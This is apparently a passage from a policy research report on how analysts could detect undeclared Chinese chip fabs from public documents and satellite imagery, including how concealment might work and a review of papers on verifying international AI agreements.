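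The choice of test fabs matters more than how the score is calculated. A test set of the large SMIC and CXMT sites would give too high a score, because those fabs are well known, very large and therefore easy to find. A fair set would include lines like Yandong's and WeEn's, a fab filed under a generic title, and at least one site whose project stalled. New and converted buildings should have separate scores.

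Another test uses the Entity List, to which BIS added Pensun, SwaySure and SiEn in December 2024. A searcher using only material published before then could check whether the method would have identified them. The searcher must not already know the names, so an analyst who has read about Huawei's suppliers should give the test to someone else or wait for new listings.

The same test can check the grades. If the searcher called ten sites "operating" and acceptance reports later show that seven were, the probability assigned to that grade should be about 70 per cent, whatever the analyst first assumed.

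### Deliberate concealment

Everything so far concerns fabs that are obscure but not deliberately hidden. A government or company that wanted to hide a fab would choose its site and paperwork to make it hard for outsiders to find.

#### Why a fab is hard to hide

Keeping a working fab secret means keeping its workers and many outsiders quiet. Toolmakers usually send engineers to install and service their machines, and gas suppliers, the power company and waste contractors all deal with the site. The several hundred skilled workers also have friends, former colleagues and job profiles.

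Wastewater volume alone can point to a new line, even one that takes no new land. Yandong's existing plant was discharging 2,339 cubic metres a day, and the company expected the 300 mm line to add 3,084, more than doubling the site's discharge. An outside analyst cannot read the meter, but the water company can, and a city planning its treatment capacity may publish the total.

If five such trails each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret fab in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. But the trails are probably not independent in China. Local officials may control the permits, tenders and newspapers, and state-owned companies may supply the power and water, so one instruction could hide several trails at once.

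#### Why a small line could escape

Yandong's project also shows how little a new line can add to an existing plant. It needed 265 more people at a site with 1,830. It would draw its gas and power through existing connections, and extra lorries would not stand out at a busy loading dock. The project's title describes a line built on "complete sets of domestic equipment". If that is accurate, customs records of imported tools would show little or nothing. Yandong was not hiding the line, which is easy to find in its permit, but without the permit there would be very little evidence of it.

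A small line can matter for AI. At about 20 finished Ascend 950 processors per wafer, 1,000 wafers a month would produce 240,000 chips a year, about a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, though those processors would also need memory. By the usual ratio for 7 nm-class chips, the line would need 1,200 to 1,900 square metres of cleanroom. A real line would need more, because it must have at least one of every kind of tool, and its yields would probably be worse. It could still fit comfortably into the 30,000 square metres of floor that WeEn took over in a car plant.

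The easiest way to hide advanced chip production may be to use a known fab. If a company runs advanced wafers through a plant that everyone believes makes 28 nm chips, the fab count is still correct but the estimate of AI chips is wrong, and better satellite images would not fix it.

#### What researchers on AI treaties claim

Several researchers have studied how governments could check compliance with an international agreement limiting AI. Hidden fabs would threaten such an agreement because it would have to account for AI chips. Their papers offer useful ideas about detection, but most of the claims in them are expert judgement.

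*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite sensing as a way to detect unauthorised data centres and chip plants from their appearance and heat, but it discusses only data centres in detail. Its precedents come from nuclear monitoring. Inspectors use satellite images to check what a state has declared, and analysts spotted new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site, which people were already watching, so neither is a case of finding a site nobody knew about. The discovery of China's missile silo fields is a closer match, though that search was much easier than a search for unlisted fabs.

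Wasil and colleagues are more persuasive on inspections. They argue that an inspector inside a fab could estimate its maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. They also suggest that finding an extreme ultraviolet machine would show what kind of chips the plant can make. Not finding one wouldn't rule out 7 nm-class chips, which SMIC makes without such machines. An inspector could also measure the cleanroom directly, which would remove one source of error in estimates made from the roof, but the space needed per wafer would still be uncertain.

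The same paper proposes monitoring customs data for imports that exceed the needs of declared sites, but notes that making the goods locally would get around this check. It concludes that remote methods are weak against "concerted attempts at concealment". Its review was not systematic, and it leaves for future work exercises in which one team tries to hide a site and another tries to find it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips from the moment of manufacture. They think a state could easily hide a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Monitoring chip supply is comparatively easy, they write, because fewer than 20 fabs are necessary for AI chip production.

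That figure comes from published accounts of the industry, which leave out any fab that nobody has reported. The argument depends on there being no significant unlisted fab, so it cannot be evidence that none exists. It is strongest where all chipmakers depend on the same few foreign toolmakers, and it weakens as China makes more of its own equipment. Scher and Thiergart present their feasibility ratings as rough estimates.

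Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about satellites in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute. They propose six main layers of verification, including monitoring devices on chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence, and include satellite images and open sources only as "less robust" supplements. The paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and RAND had not yet put it through formal peer review. Many of the technologies it describes have not been built or stress-tested.

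Baker and colleagues argue that someone who wants to avoid detection will choose the route with the lowest chance of being caught, so a detection system is about as strong as its weakest part. High scores on ordinary fabs are therefore weak evidence that a method would find a fab whose owner has studied it. They also note that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, which again makes a small line easier to hide.

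The nearest thing to a real test comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well past agreements caught violations. The strongest monitoring systems had no known major failures and detected the few recorded serious attempts to cheat. But this is a small sample, and it leaves out any violations that went undetected.

Earlier nuclear safeguards focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. According to Baker, that failure led governments to strengthen the system, which now relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and on inspectors who can visit a suspect site. An outside analyst looking for Chinese fabs has neither, so the system's better record since then is weak evidence of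 how well fabs can be found using public documents and satellite images.
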